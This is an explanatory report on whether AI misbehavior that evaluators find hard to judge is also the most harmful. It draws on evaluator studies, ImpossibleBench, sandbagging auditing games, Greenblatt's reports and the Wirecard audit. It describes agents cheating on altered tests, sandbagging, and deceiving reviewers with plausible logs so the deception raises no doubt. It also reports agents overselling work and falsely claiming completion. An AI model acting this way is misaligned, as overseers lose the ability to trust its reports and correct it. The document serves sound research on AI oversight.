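# Do hard-to-evaluate cases coincide with the most consequential AI misbehavior?

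## What makes a case hard to judge and what makes it consequential

AI systems now write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own, and the organizations that use them rely on evaluators to check some of this work for mistakes and misconduct. An evaluator is a person or an AI system that judges another AI system's output or behavior, for example by reading code or the log of an agent (an AI system that acts over many steps, using tools). Evaluators cannot check everything. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attribute at least 75% of their new code to AI, and expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

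A team that can review only a few outputs might choose those it finds hardest to judge, and some evidence supports this. In a finance application described in *Pinocchio* (2026), the half of a language model's outputs with the lowest confidence scores contained 83% of the observed errors. But that figure counts every error equally. A team worried about serious harm needs to know whether misbehavior would also do the most damage in the cases that are hard to judge. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to ranking answers by risk alone, because the value of a review also depends on the error's impact, the chance of repairing it and the resources the review takes.

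### Four senses of "hard"

People call a case hard for at least four reasons. *Evaluator doubt* is how unsure an evaluator reports being about a judgment. *Evaluator error* is how often the judgment is wrong, regardless of how sure the evaluator was. *Disagreement* is how often evaluators judge the same case differently. *Task difficulty* is how hard the task is for the AI system doing it, which is separate from how hard the result is to judge.

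Evaluators are often less accurate when they are less confident. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether lay people could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Accuracy rose from about 30% at level 2 of a seven-point confidence scale to 82% at level 7, so even the most confident judgments were wrong nearly one time in five. AI evaluators can show the same pattern. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, an AI judge that returns a verdict and a probability but no reasoning. JEV was right on 55% of the items where its confidence was below 0.6 and on 98% of those where its confidence was 1.

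In another test from the same study, the judges' confidence did not track their accuracy. Li and colleagues had JEV and two OpenAI models judge 200 prose responses without any reference text to check them against. Human labelers had marked half of the responses as containing invented facts. The three judges agreed with the labels 54% to 56% of the time, little better than chance, but their average confidence ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. Their less confident verdicts were not wrong more often. Confidence detected the judges' errors with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.51. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

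Evaluators can achieve a respectable AUROC and still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts rated how far they agreed with the judge's outputs, some of which contained errors the researchers had planted. The AUROC was 0.77, meaning that experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct output 77% of the time. Yet they actively disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors.

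The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* lists two ways evaluation can fail that fit this division. One is "cluelessness", where people cannot tell what to think of an output. The other is reward hacking, where an AI gets a good score in a way the task setter did not intend, such as by bypassing the tests on a piece of code. Unlike cluelessness, a successful hack leads people to a wrong judgment, perhaps without raising any doubt.

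Comparing evaluators misses the cases that they all get wrong. On the 2,332 items where JEV was fully confident, it and the much more expensive GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two. They shared about 50 apparent errors, which comparing the two judges would not reveal. Many of these may be mistakes in the answer key, however. A human checked 26 answers that both judges had supposedly got wrong on one of the benchmarks, and found that the evidence did not support the labels for 24 of them. Some judgments have no firm answer key. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic evaluators with human labels and found that none beat a trivial baseline at telling whether an agent had complied with policy, a question the human annotators also found hard.

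Task difficulty differs most from the rest. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a theorem is crisp, however long it takes to find the proof. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though people judge some of them easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In the terms above, this flaw is evaluator error. It doesn't imply doubt or disagreement, because a whole field can confidently share a mistaken belief.

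A task can be impossible for an agent to complete honestly but easy for an evaluator to judge. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks that come with automatic tests and alters the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, but the altered test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The agent is told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so no honest solution can pass. An evaluator who knows about the alteration can therefore treat any pass as cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) still scores the benchmark by that rule, after removing tasks whose altered test files were broken.

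The same transcripts become hard to judge when the evaluator doesn't know about the alteration. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the records of agents that had passed. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short, single-file puzzles but only 42% to 65% on realistic software projects with many files. How hard a case is to judge therefore depends on both the case and the evaluator. A team that reviews "the hard cases" is reviewing the cases that are hard for its own evaluators, given what they know.

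### Consequence and misbehavior

Consequence is the harm that follows if misbehavior in a case goes uncaught. It depends on what the output does, who relies on it and whether anyone can undo the result. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the loss may be permanent even though any reader of the log would understand what happened. A subtle fallacy in an essay may escape every expert but do no harm because nobody acts on the essay.

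Some cases are both hard to judge and consequential. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a flaw in AI research can pass into models trained on the basis of that research, where it is expensive to remove and perhaps impossible to detect. It is much harder to say whether such cases are typical, because few experiments measure consequences. Most research on evaluators only counts errors. Park and colleagues do include consequences in their benchmark, where a wrong number has an impact of 1 and a conclusion that does not match the evidence has an impact of 3. They chose these weights by type of error and say that future work should check them against human reviewers.

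Misbehavior also differs from honest error. An AI system misbehaves when it does something its instructions or developers' evident purpose rule out, such as faking a test result or getting around a security control. It makes an honest error when it attempts the task as set but fails, for example because it misread a requirement. Bodkin and colleagues draw a similar line between misaligned output and accidental flaws.

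It can be hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive or has made a mistake. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool stop using outdated option names. The altered test required the outdated name, and the model wrote code that preferred it, explaining that this preserved "backward compatibility". The AI monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. The harm need not depend on whether the model intended to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems with no hidden aims could still produce research that is badly wrong but persuasive enough to lead developers to deploy a dangerous successor.

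### Two meanings of "cluster"

The claim that harmful outputs cluster in the hard cases can mean that misbehavior is more common among those cases (a higher *rate*) or that those cases account for most of the misbehavior (a large *share*). A small group of cases can have a high rate but still account for a small share.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs. Evaluators are unsure of 1,000 of them, and 20 of the 10,000 are seriously harmful. The table shows two ways those 20 might be distributed between the outputs evaluators are unsure of and the rest.

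| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs among the 1,000 unsure cases | 16 | 4 |
| Harmful outputs among the other 9,000 | 4 | 16 |
| Rate among the unsure cases | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Rate among the others | 0.044% | 0.18% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 36 | 2.25 |
| Share of the harm in the unsure cases | 80% | 20% |

In both patterns, cases the evaluators were unsure about are more likely to be harmful than cases they were sure about, so a researcher who compared only the rates would report a cluster both times. In pattern B, though, 80% of the harmful outputs are in cases the evaluators were sure about. A team that reviewed all 1,000 unsure cases would cover four harmful outputs, compared with an average of two in 1,000 cases picked at random, but it would miss the other 16.

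If evaluators are unsure about a fraction *f* of cases, and each uncertain case is *r* times as likely to be harmful as any other, then the uncertain cases account for *rf* / (*rf* + 1 − *f*) of the harm. That share is more than half only when *r* is greater than (1 − *f*) / *f*. For example, if evaluators are unsure about one case in ten, the uncertain cases account for most of the harm only if each is more than nine times as likely to be harmful as any other case.

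Whether most of a model's errors fall on hard-to-judge cases can depend on the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared the judgments of several AI models with the consensus of human annotators on 100 samples, 79 that the annotators found clear and 21 that they were unsure about. GPT-5-mini erred on 7 of the 21 unclear samples and 8 of the 79 clear ones. Its error rate was more than three times as high on the unclear samples, but just over half of its errors were on the clear ones. GPT-5.2 made most of its errors on the unclear samples, with 6 there and 3 on the clear ones.

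How hard a case is to judge depends as much on the evaluator as on the case. On one set of paired answers in the study by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the 17 judges, but 53% of its errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 21% for the less accurate JEV. An evaluator that is seldom unsure has a small *f*, so the cases it is unsure about will include little of the harm unless harmful cases are much more likely than others to make it unsure. All of these numbers concern ordinary mistakes in judgment, so they cannot establish whether seriously harmful misbehavior falls among the cases that evaluators are unsure about.

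### Experiments that bear on the question

Several lines of AI safety research come closer to addressing the question. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems that know more or can do more than their evaluators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having capable systems debate each other, but cautions that these methods might not scale to superhuman systems. In work on reward hacking, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes rigging tests, tampering with the environment a program runs in, and neglecting aspects of quality that the score doesn't measure.

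Sandbagging is performing below one's real ability on an evaluation, which conceals that ability. A model might sandbag a test of dangerous capabilities to avoid restrictions on its use. It might also hold back on safety work such as security review, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) focuses on this second case.

In an auditing game, one team builds models, some with a planted flaw, and another team, the auditors, must say which have it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to underperform unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password let the researchers prove that an ability was hidden rather than missing, so they could score the auditors against known answers.

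### Three views

One view is that the hardest cases to judge are the most dangerous. One reason, from Bowkis and colleagues, is that deciding whether the next AI system is safe to deploy involves judgments that people systematically get wrong, and a wrong answer could be catastrophic. A rival view is that dangerous outputs can look easy to judge, either because the harm is obvious to anyone who looks or because a confident evaluator sees no reason to doubt a bad output. Others hold that misbehavior concentrates where review is weak, because a system might deliberately seek out the gaps or because training might remove the faults that evaluators catch and leave the rest.

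People who think the hardest cases are the most dangerous should expect something like pattern A, if "hardest" means the cases evaluators are unsure about, while those who think dangerous outputs can look easy to judge should expect pattern B. If misbehavior shifts to cases that get weak review, neither pattern will last, because close review of the 1,000 unsure cases would eventually shift the harm to the other 9,000.

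The views therefore differ on questions that researchers can test. They differ on whether agents cheat more as tasks get harder, and on whether training for an evaluator's approval moves errors to what the evaluator cannot check. They also differ on whether evaluators doubt and disagree more about harmful outputs than harmless ones, and on whether auditors suspect the models that really have a flaw. Finally, they lead to different expectations about whether the serious incidents of 2026 were hard to recognize or obvious to anyone who was looking.

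## The view that the hardest cases to judge are the most dangerous

The most developed argument for this view concerns alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. One leading plan for making very advanced AI safe is to hand more and more of this research to AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute consider a version in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. The research would feed into an overall safety assessment, which would estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability were high enough, the developers would deploy the new agent.

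Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. They are concerned that the assessment depends on tasks that people judge poorly.

### Which research is hard to check

Research that makes AI more capable has a short feedback loop. A team trains a model, measures it on a benchmark, changes the training and tries again. Alignment researchers can't do the equivalent, since that would mean deploying an AI where it could cause serious harm and waiting to see whether it did. They study proxies instead, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and probes of a model's internals. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the AI in real use, a task with no clear criteria for success.

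Tasks that look easy to evaluate can include subtasks that are hard to evaluate. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behavior must decide which behaviors to look for, what situations to put the model in and how to interpret the results.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether as an example of a mistaken belief that a whole field shared. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travels through this invisible medium, despite the lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physics recovered because physicists could keep testing their ideas.

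Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, which includes much of the work on AI capabilities, the main question is whether a clear metric improved. In "normal science", such as biology, evaluators ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting, but they can check ideas against data or with mathematics. In "conceptual research", they can do neither when they need to evaluate the work, so they can only think and argue about it, as people do in philosophy. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it.

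Much alignment research is normal science by this standard, including experiments on whether auditors can detect a model's hidden objectives. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating this research, and suggests having the automated researchers study evaluation itself. They could, for example, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people catch the mistakes. But he regards a safety case, an argument that a system is safe to deploy, as partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgment of risk. Like Bowkis and colleagues, he sees a serious difficulty in the judgment made just before deployment.

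They describe different warning signs, though. Carlsmith points to the persistent disagreement in conceptual fields, which a team could notice and act on. The physicists who believed in the aether mostly agreed with one another, so a team that gave extra review only to disputed cases would have accepted the aether without it.

### What review leaves behind

Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in AI-generated research to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose the research contains 100 easy errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which they catch 20% of the time. After review, 10 easy errors and 80 hard ones remain, so the hard errors' share of the total rises from half to 89%.

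The size of this effect depends on the starting mix and on how much of the work reviewers look at.

| Starting errors | Amount reviewed | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Hard errors as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy, 100 hard | All | 10 | 80 | 89% |
| 180 easy, 20 hard | All | 18 | 16 | 47% |
| 100 easy, 100 hard | A random quarter | 77.5 | 95 | 55% |

When hard errors are rare at first, as in the middle row, they can remain a minority even after full review. In the last row, most of the easy errors remain because nobody checked them. The filtering argument is therefore strongest for work that people review thoroughly, such as the documents behind a major safety decision, and much weaker for most AI output.

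Training on human feedback can also filter errors, because it rewards a model for work that people approve of. This discourages the errors they notice and may encourage the ones they don't. If training first removed the same proportions of the errors in the top row as review does, review would then leave 1 easy error and 64 hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues add that this pressure could make errors harder to spot over time, which experiments can test.

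They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. Anyone who noticed the name could fix it in seconds. Agents also work quickly, which puts reviewers under pressure to skim. Future agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

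Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors by current systems are relatively easy to catch, because models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. The claim that the remaining errors will be the hard ones is mostly a forecast about more capable agents doing work that is harder to verify.

The filtering argument also applies to harmless errors. If all 200 errors in the example were spelling mistakes, 89% of those left would still be hard to catch. And if each easy error did more than eight times as much damage as each hard one, the 10 remaining easy errors would do more total damage than the 80 hard ones. Concluding that the hardest cases are the most dangerous therefore requires a separate reason to think that each hard error does at least comparable damage.

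### Evidence that fails together

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every piece of research behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But they might all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, none of them is good evidence.

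Suppose an assessor starts with even odds on whether the agent is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is not scheming. Ten independent papers double the odds against scheming ten times, to 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. If the papers are all right or all wrong together, ten provide no more evidence than one. The odds against scheming are then only 2 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 33%.

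Shared assumptions are one source of such correlation. The agents may also share training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and the human reviewers may share biases. Some of these links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown or appear suddenly. For example, if a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, the arguments in every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

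An assessor could try to avoid the problem by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing scalable oversight methods do not solve it either. These methods typically split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers in a simple way, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

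Reviewers who check the hardest cases one at a time could miss this kind of mistake. They could read all ten papers closely and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in how the assessor combined them.

### Why a missed error might do more damage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in hard-to-judge cases are dangerous because there may be no second chance to correct them. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the deployment of a dangerous AI before anyone found the error. Carlsmith makes the same contrast with capabilities research, where a flawed result may waste a training run but the team can try again.

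This is a good reason to think that one kind of hard-to-judge output is very consequential. It doesn't extend to hard-to-judge work in general, because the danger comes from acting on the assessment before its errors are discovered. One reader, commenting on the post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, pointed out that much work is hard to check only at first. It may be impossible to evaluate a strategy memo on the day it arrives, but six months later its predictions will have come true or failed. A company that can wait, or can reverse its decision, loses little if it can't judge the memo immediately.

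People can also take irreversible steps based on work that is easy to check. Carlsmith himself worries less about evaluation failures in several other uses of AI for safety, including forecasting, cybersecurity and hardware for monitoring the use of computing power, but the stakes in these tasks are high. A security flaw that let someone steal a powerful model could be disastrous even if a competent engineer would have recognized it in a minute.

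Difficulty is also linked to harm more generally, because hard-to-spot errors last longer and more work can build on them. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually design the metrics used to measure alignment. A subtle flaw in one of these metrics would affect all later research that tried to improve scores on it. The amount of harm would still depend on whether anyone used that research to make an important decision.

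Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that people will come under growing pressure to let AI systems make hard-to-judge decisions. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he describes a future in which AIs do almost all the work of aligning their successors and managing other risks, including messy, conceptually confusing tasks whose results humans cannot check effectively. Deferring to AIs that do such tasks badly could lead directly to catastrophe.

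But the first AIs to take over would not have to be perfect. If they were good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, they could correct some of their own shortcomings. Greenblatt tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance that they would manage the risks if they had a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over outside dangers like rival AI projects. On this account, the outcome depends much more on whether the first AIs are good enough overall than on any single error they make.

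### What Greenblatt observed

The argument by Bowkis and colleagues requires only honest mistakes. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Greenblatt offers evidence of misbehavior from his own experience with AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. They did this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program. On some very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, they cheated well over half the time.

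Greenblatt asked an agent to set up some new computers with an existing script. The script reported errors, but the agent told him the job was done. In another case, he asked an agent to combine several attempts at improving a score. One attempt was blatantly cheating, but the agent did not clearly point this out, so Greenblatt wasted time refining a combination that included it.

Having a second AI review the work helped, but the reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups, and they were much more likely to miss cheating when they weren't told what kind to look for. When agents cheated, they achieved less but their work looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its own work.

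He suspects the cause is training on hard-to-grade tasks. If a grader cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good, training rewards both. The models then learn to produce work that looks successful, probably through a mix of habits rather than a deliberate plan.

Greenblatt thinks AI misbehavior on hard-to-check tasks hurts safety work more than capabilities work, because safety work has more of those tasks. He thinks overselling and cheating currently hurt safety work only modestly more, but he expects the gap to grow as companies fix the problems that matter most commercially. He also finds that models put little effort into conceptual writing, which he thinks clearly hurts safety work more. If misbehavior makes a model less useful, developers need a more capable and therefore riskier model to get the same help.

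Many of the episodes he describes were not hard to recognize. When he asked the agent whether one of the combined attempts was cheating, it immediately replied that it was. When he asked agents whether they had completed all their instructions, they typically replied that they had not. The tasks were hard for an automatic grader to score, but a person could often expose the problem with one question. His report therefore supports the claim that misbehavior is common where automatic checks are weak more than the claim that misbehavior is hard to judge. The harm in these examples was also small, mostly wasted time.

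This is also one person's experience, and Greenblatt says his way of working probably makes such behavior more common and more visible. He often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. These tasks tend to be hard both to do and to check, so one cannot tell from his observations which difficulty matters more. He could also be undercounting misbehavior on the hardest work, since he can report only what he discovered.

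Other users have described similar problems. One commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* wrote that Opus 4.6 broke working code several times a week and then claimed, usually without checking, that the test had already been failing. Another quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match and altered an uncertainty band to make it look smoother. An AI company employee replied that current models do not strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit to them when asked. Greenblatt agreed with the second point. These accounts do not establish how common the behavior is, because people with complaints are more likely to comment.

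### Whether commercial pressure will fix the problem

Customers dislike AI systems that pretend to have finished a job, so companies have good reason to fix this. Greenblatt agrees, and in April 2026 he estimated about a 70% chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for work like his own, on tasks equally close to the limits of the AI systems of the time.

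Models have since improved, at least in coding. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any previous Anthropic model to leave flawed code unreported. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

Greenblatt still thinks similar misbehavior will very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and checking the work may be little easier than doing it. If so, commercial pressure would have the same effect as the review in the earlier example. It would remove the faults that customers can detect, which would reduce misbehavior overall, but a larger share of what remained would be in work that nobody can check well.

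*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (nostalgebraist, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this forecast. Nostalgebraist uses two recent models, Fable 5 and Sol, and reports that neither tries to cheat on ordinary coding tasks. Nostalgebraist also finds Sol very good at software design, and better than earlier models, though no automatic test can verify this skill. A commenter who sided with Greenblatt replied that models still cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding, and suspected that companies train models on software design by having other models grade their work against written criteria. If that is right, companies can improve some work that no test can verify, but only where a grader can recognize quality.

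How much such improvements help safety research depends partly on how different it is from other work. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that it does not differ drastically from research in other fields. If so, methods that companies develop for paying customers should also work for safety research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that even normal science depends heavily on conceptual progress, which would give companies a commercial reason to make AI better at conceptual work too. Carlsmith, however, considered it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. In that case, companies could have AI that excels at the work they sell long before they have AI they can trust to assess its successors.

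## The view that dangerous outputs can look easy

There are several reasons to expect much of the harm to come from outputs that evaluators approve without hesitation. Some apply even if the AI system isn't trying to hide anything.

### Deception and doubt

An evaluator's doubt depends on the evidence, and a deceptive agent controls some of that evidence. If an agent claims to have run a test that it skipped, and supplies a plausible log, the evaluator sees roughly what an honest run would have produced and has no reason to feel unsure. A log with the wrong date might prompt a closer look. The deceptions that evaluators miss will therefore mostly be those that raised little doubt.

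Deceptive outputs that look easy to evaluate can mislead a team about where its problems are. Suppose an agent writes 50 deceptive reports, 10 of them clumsy and 40 convincing. The evaluators are unsure about the clumsy ones, investigate, and find all 10. They pass the other 40. Every deception the team knows about came from a report that raised doubt, but 80% of the deceptions raised none. The team could discover this only by investigating some of the reports its evaluators were sure about.

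The argument applies even if deceptive work looks only as good as honest work. In that case, if evaluators are unsure about one case in ten, those cases will include about a tenth of the deceptions, no more than a random sample of the same size would.

Sandbagging may raise even less suspicion, because failure is common. A model that scores 20% on a test of hacking ability might be weak, or it might be capable of 80% and holding back, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score. Most low scores do come from a lack of ability, and that explanation is reassuring, so developers have little reason to look further. An ordinary evaluator also has no password, like the one in the sandbagging auditing game, that would reveal a hidden ability.

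### Short acts and rare ones

An agent can delete a database with one command or send a password to an outsider in one message. Anyone who read that command or message carefully would understand it. But it may be one line among thousands in a log, and agents often delete files and use passwords for good reasons. A reviewer who reads the log afterwards may also recognize the problem too late to prevent the harm.

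People miss rare things even when they are looking for them. Psychologists have studied this with visual search, in which people report whether a picture contains a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, describe the best-known result, from a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. Searchers looked at pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

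Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment but let half of the participants press a key to correct their previous answer. The participants, twenty young adults, looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The table compares these experiments with a later one in a hospital.

| Task | How often targets appeared | Misses when common | Misses when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
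| Simulated baggage, 2005 | 50% or 1% | 7% | 30% |
| Tools, no correction key | 50% or 2% | 10% | 31% |
| Tools, with correction key | 50% or 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Mammograms in a hospital and a laboratory | 50% or about 1% | 12% | 30% |

Searchers with the correction key first missed 27% of the rare tools, then cut this to 10% by correcting themselves. They had seen many of the tools they first missed but had answered too fast. They did doubt these answers, but only a moment after giving them, so a reviewer who can revisit a decision may correct many such errors.

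Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explain the cancers that radiologists miss, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern in breast cancer screening. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into the everyday work of 14 radiologists. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic, and all six laboratory readers found 7 of those 15. However, the two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers.

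The effect seems to come far more from how much evidence people demand than from how well they see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift in how much evidence they needed may be smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after every picture whether they had been right, and people doing real screening often don't get this feedback.

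Demanding more evidence can be reasonable when a condition is rare. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as likely to appear on the scan of a patient with cancer as on the scan of a patient without it. If half of all patients have cancer, a patient with the shadow has a 91% chance of cancer. If 1% do, the chance is only about 9%, so a radiologist who sees the same shadow can be fairly confident that the patient does not have cancer. The radiologist will usually be right. But when a problem is rare, this reasoning can lead an evaluator to pass a suspicious case with confidence, which makes it a poor way to decide what to investigate if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

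Reviewers may miss problems even more often when they have to watch for many kinds, each extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The data came from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

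People may not notice dangerous things more readily than harmless ones. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* tested whether rarity impairs detection of threatening targets, such as snakes, less than detection of harmless ones, such as rabbits, and found no sign that threats get priority.

However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. This is some evidence against the claim that people overlook rare harms however obvious they are. It is also unclear how well any of these numbers apply to an engineer reading an agent's log, and they are an even weaker guide to AI evaluators. Still, they show that an output being easy to recognize is a poor reason to assume someone will notice it.

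### The missing money at Wirecard

Few AI cases involve both a large harm and a known truth, but the financial scandal at Wirecard, a German payments company, involved both. Wirecard was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. It collapsed in June 2020 after revealing that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had audited it for about a decade.

Cash in a bank is among the simplest things for an auditor to confirm, because the auditor can ask the bank. Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion at OCBC, a Singapore bank, in accounts managed by a trustee. EY did not check these balances directly with OCBC between 2016 and 2018, according to people with first-hand knowledge cited in the Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. It relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. EY has pointed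 to Singapore's bank secrecy laws. Fortune (2020) reported that Wirecard said in 2019 the money had moved to the Philippines, and that EY saw statements from accounts there. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held such an account with it.

Germany's parliament appointed a special investigator, Martin Wambach of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's work. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* describes his finding that EY missed signs of fraud risk in the audits for 2014 to 2016 and accepted executives' verbal assurances on key questions. For 2018, Wambach concluded that EY appeared to have checked the revenue from Wirecard's Asian partners only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. The available data were not detailed enough to check individual transactions.

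Besides looking at statements, EY used test purchases from merchants' shops as evidence for 2018, although Rödl & Partner notes irregularities in that evidence in the addendum. Rödl & Partner also criticizes EY for not adequately verifying the transactions of the largest merchant at one partner, PayEasy, and for not reconciling the figures for PayEasy's other merchants.

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. APAS fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from major new audit work for two years (Accounting Today, *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*). EY dropped its appeal in 2024 but said it did not agree with all of the findings (The Irish Times, 2024).

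The courts have not settled who was responsible for the false records. A Munich court declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they overstated the company's assets, but according to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that the verdict in the criminal trial of former chief executive Markus Braun and two other defendants is due on 14 January.

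Tracing payments through partner companies in Asia was difficult, and the records may not have allowed it, but asking a bank about a balance was routine, and the answer could have exposed the problem. EY approved the accounts because it accepted evidence from the people whose claims it was meant to test. Someone evaluating an AI agent is in a similar position if they read the agent's summary of its work without looking at the files it changed.

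Wirecard is an imperfect example of harm that raised no doubt, because its auditors had a warning. Wambach (2021) devotes a section to how EY responded to a whistleblower's allegations in 2016. We also can't estimate from a single famous failure how often auditors approve false accounts. But the case shows that a very large falsehood can depend on a claim that someone could check with one letter.

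### If the evaluator was wrong, was the case hard?

People who think the hardest cases are the most dangerous can reply that evaluators who confidently approve a harmful output have made an error, and that one sense in which a case can be hard to judge is that evaluators get it wrong. In that sense, the Wirecard balances and the missed cancers were hard cases, so these examples of dangerous outputs that look easy would support their view.

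This is a fair point about words. But if every mistaken approval counts as a hard case, then the harm that evaluators miss comes from hard cases by definition, and the claim is no help in deciding where to look.

Reviewers need a way to choose cases before anyone knows the correct answers. Evaluators can report their doubt as they judge, so a team can review the least certain judgments first. It cannot select cases by error in the same way, because it would need the correct answers to know which judgments were wrong. In pattern B above, calling the 16 harmful outputs that raised no doubt "hard" therefore does not help anyone find them.

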